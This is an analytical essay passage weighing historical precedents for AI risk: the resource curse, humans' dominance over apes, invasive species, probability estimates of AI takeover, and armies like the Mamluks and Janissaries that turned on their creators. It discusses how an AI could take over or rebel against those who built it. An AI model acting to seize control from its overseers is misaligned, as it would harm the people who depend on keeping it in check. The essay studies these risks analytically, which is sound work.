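Political scientists have published hundreds of studies of whether natural resources harm the countries that have them. Ross's review of this work, *What have we learned about the resource curse?* (2014), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps start violent conflicts in poor and middle-income countries. His later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), added that researchers still disagree considerably about how oil causes these problems. The mechanism matters because AI will share some features of oil and lack others. AI revenue might also prop up dictators if oil does so by freeing them from taxing people, but the lesson would be different if oil causes harm because armed groups can seize oil fields.

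Smith and Waldner doubt that oil generally harms democracy. They find the effect mostly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and attribute even that to survivorship bias. If larger neighbors absorbed every small monarchy that had no oil to pay for its independence, the small monarchies left would all have oil, and oil would seem to cause monarchy even if it had only kept small states independent. Once they correct for this bias, they find no evidence that oil harms democracy. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a lot of oil, and in recent decades oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

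Research on public services has a different bias. Many studies compare oil states with other countries that have the same income per person. But oil raises a country's measured income, so these studies compare a country that has just struck oil with one that grew rich over generations by educating its people. The oil state will seem to neglect education even if oil improved its schools. Eibl and Hertog note that the few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources improve health and education.

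The evidence for a general resource curse is therefore weaker than its use in arguments about AI suggests. But the case of Oman supports the claim that governments look after people they need or fear. Drago and Laine argue that AI could remove the fear as well, since a government with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones could detect and defeat a revolt. They also expect rulers who made concessions under threat to withdraw them later. Eibl and Hertog, by contrast, expect welfare programs to last because canceling one gives the opposition something to rally around, but this applies only if the opposition is still dangerous.

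There is no historical example of a state that needed its people for neither money nor force. Even the richest rentier states, the oil monarchies, needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human labor and thought. They rely instead on a theory about what makes governments responsive, and oil states provide only a partial test of it.

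### Humans and other apes

The best-known precedent for AI takeover is the human species. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide to do with their forests. Many people attribute this power to human intelligence and conclude that an AI more intelligent than us would have the same power over us.

This is a single case, and humans differ from other apes in much besides individual intelligence. They have language, cooperate in large groups of strangers, and accumulate knowledge over generations. Human history helps to separate these features. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but they were few and controlled very little of the planet. Their descendants came to dominate it after they had accumulated tools, farming and institutions, so an intelligent brain was not sufficient by itself. This is only partly reassuring, because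 AI systems learn from the knowledge people have accumulated and can share what they learn by copying.

*Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, was probably the most intelligent animal on Earth for much of its existence of more than a million years, but it never dominated the planet as people do now. Being the most intelligent species is therefore not sufficient for dominance either. Neanderthals, another extinct relative, had brains as large as ours and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, soon after modern humans spread through Europe. This would be an alarming precedent if a slight mental advantage decided the outcome, but researchers have not agreed on the cause. Neanderthals were also few in number, lived through abrupt changes in climate, and interbred with modern humans, so the case can't yet support a conclusion about intelligence.

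Invasive species show that one species can displace others without being more intelligent. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds after people accidentally brought it to the island in the mid-twentieth century. The snake is not cleverer than the birds, but the birds had evolved without such a predator. An AI system might similarly do great damage through a narrow advantage that people had no defense against.

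Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to estimate probabilities from precedents of this kind. One set of estimates covers the effects of a much more capable species appearing, including the large animals that died out after humans arrived, the birds that invasive mammals wiped out on islands, and the share of land that people use. The table gives the results over 50 years.

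| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Share of resources the new species takes | almost 0 | 50% | 6.0% | 0.01% |

The two means differ so much because very small estimates pull a geometric mean down. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50% and 0.0001% is about 25%, but their geometric mean is 0.07%. Some of the small estimates adjust for how exceptional humans are, since hardly any new species has done anything comparable. Whether to make that adjustment depends on whether AI shares the features that made humans exceptional, which is the question the precedent was supposed to answer.

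Freitas-Groff combined the extinction figures with precedents such as new inventions, asteroid impacts and defective products, and estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call such exercises "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with different precedents. Freitas-Groff replies that knowing which precedents a forecast depends on is still useful. Here, the more weight people give to humans' effect on animals, the more worried about AI they should be.

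### Rulers who armed their own replacements

People build AI systems, and can test them and decide what to let them control, whereas apes did not design humans and the Aztecs did not train the Spaniards. This difference could easily change the outcome, so the closest precedents may be cases in which rulers created a force stronger than themselves.

History has many examples of armed forces turning on the rulers they served. The sultans of Egypt bought boys from the steppe, cut them off from their families and trained them as an elite cavalry, the Mamluks, who took the throne in 1250. The Ottoman sultans raised the Janissaries in much the same way to ensure their loyalty, but the corps later killed one reforming sultan and deposed others. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the Roman emperor it was supposed to protect and auctioned off his position. In 2023 the Wagner Group, a mercenary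 army that Russia had built up for its wars abroad, sent a column toward Moscow.

These cases show that a force can rebel even when its employer created it, pays it and chose its training. They don't show how often such forces rebel, because each is famous for having done so. Several hundred of Louis XVI's Swiss Guards died in 1792 after defending his palace, and Gurkha soldiers from Nepal have served Britain for two centuries without threatening its government. One difference is that the Mamluks made up the core of the sultan's army, while the Swiss Guards and the Gurkhas were each a small part of a much larger force. If that explains why the Mamluks rebelled and the others didn't, how much of a country's security and economy people hand over to AI systems may matter as much as how well they train them. To test this, a historian would need a list of hired and enslaved armies compiled without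 regard to whether they rebelled.

Similar precedents are easy to find for other fears about AI. Soviet factories that made useless nails to meet a quota illustrate a system that pursues the wrong target. The stock market crash of May 2010, which trading programs helped drive, illustrates one that acts too fast for people to intervene. Such examples are a good answer to people who dismiss these failures as science fiction. But a dozen risks with several precedents each do not add up to strong evidence of catastrophe, because each set supports a different claim and contains only cases that went wrong.

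Many of these disasters were also temporary. The market recovered most of its losses within minutes, and Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries in 1826. A precedent for permanent takeover has to be a case in which every later attempt to reverse it failed. The conquests of the Aztecs and Incas come closer to this than the nail factories do, although the descendants of the conquered peoples eventually threw off Spanish rule. The lack of any precedent for human extinction offers little reassurance, because nobody would have survived to record one.
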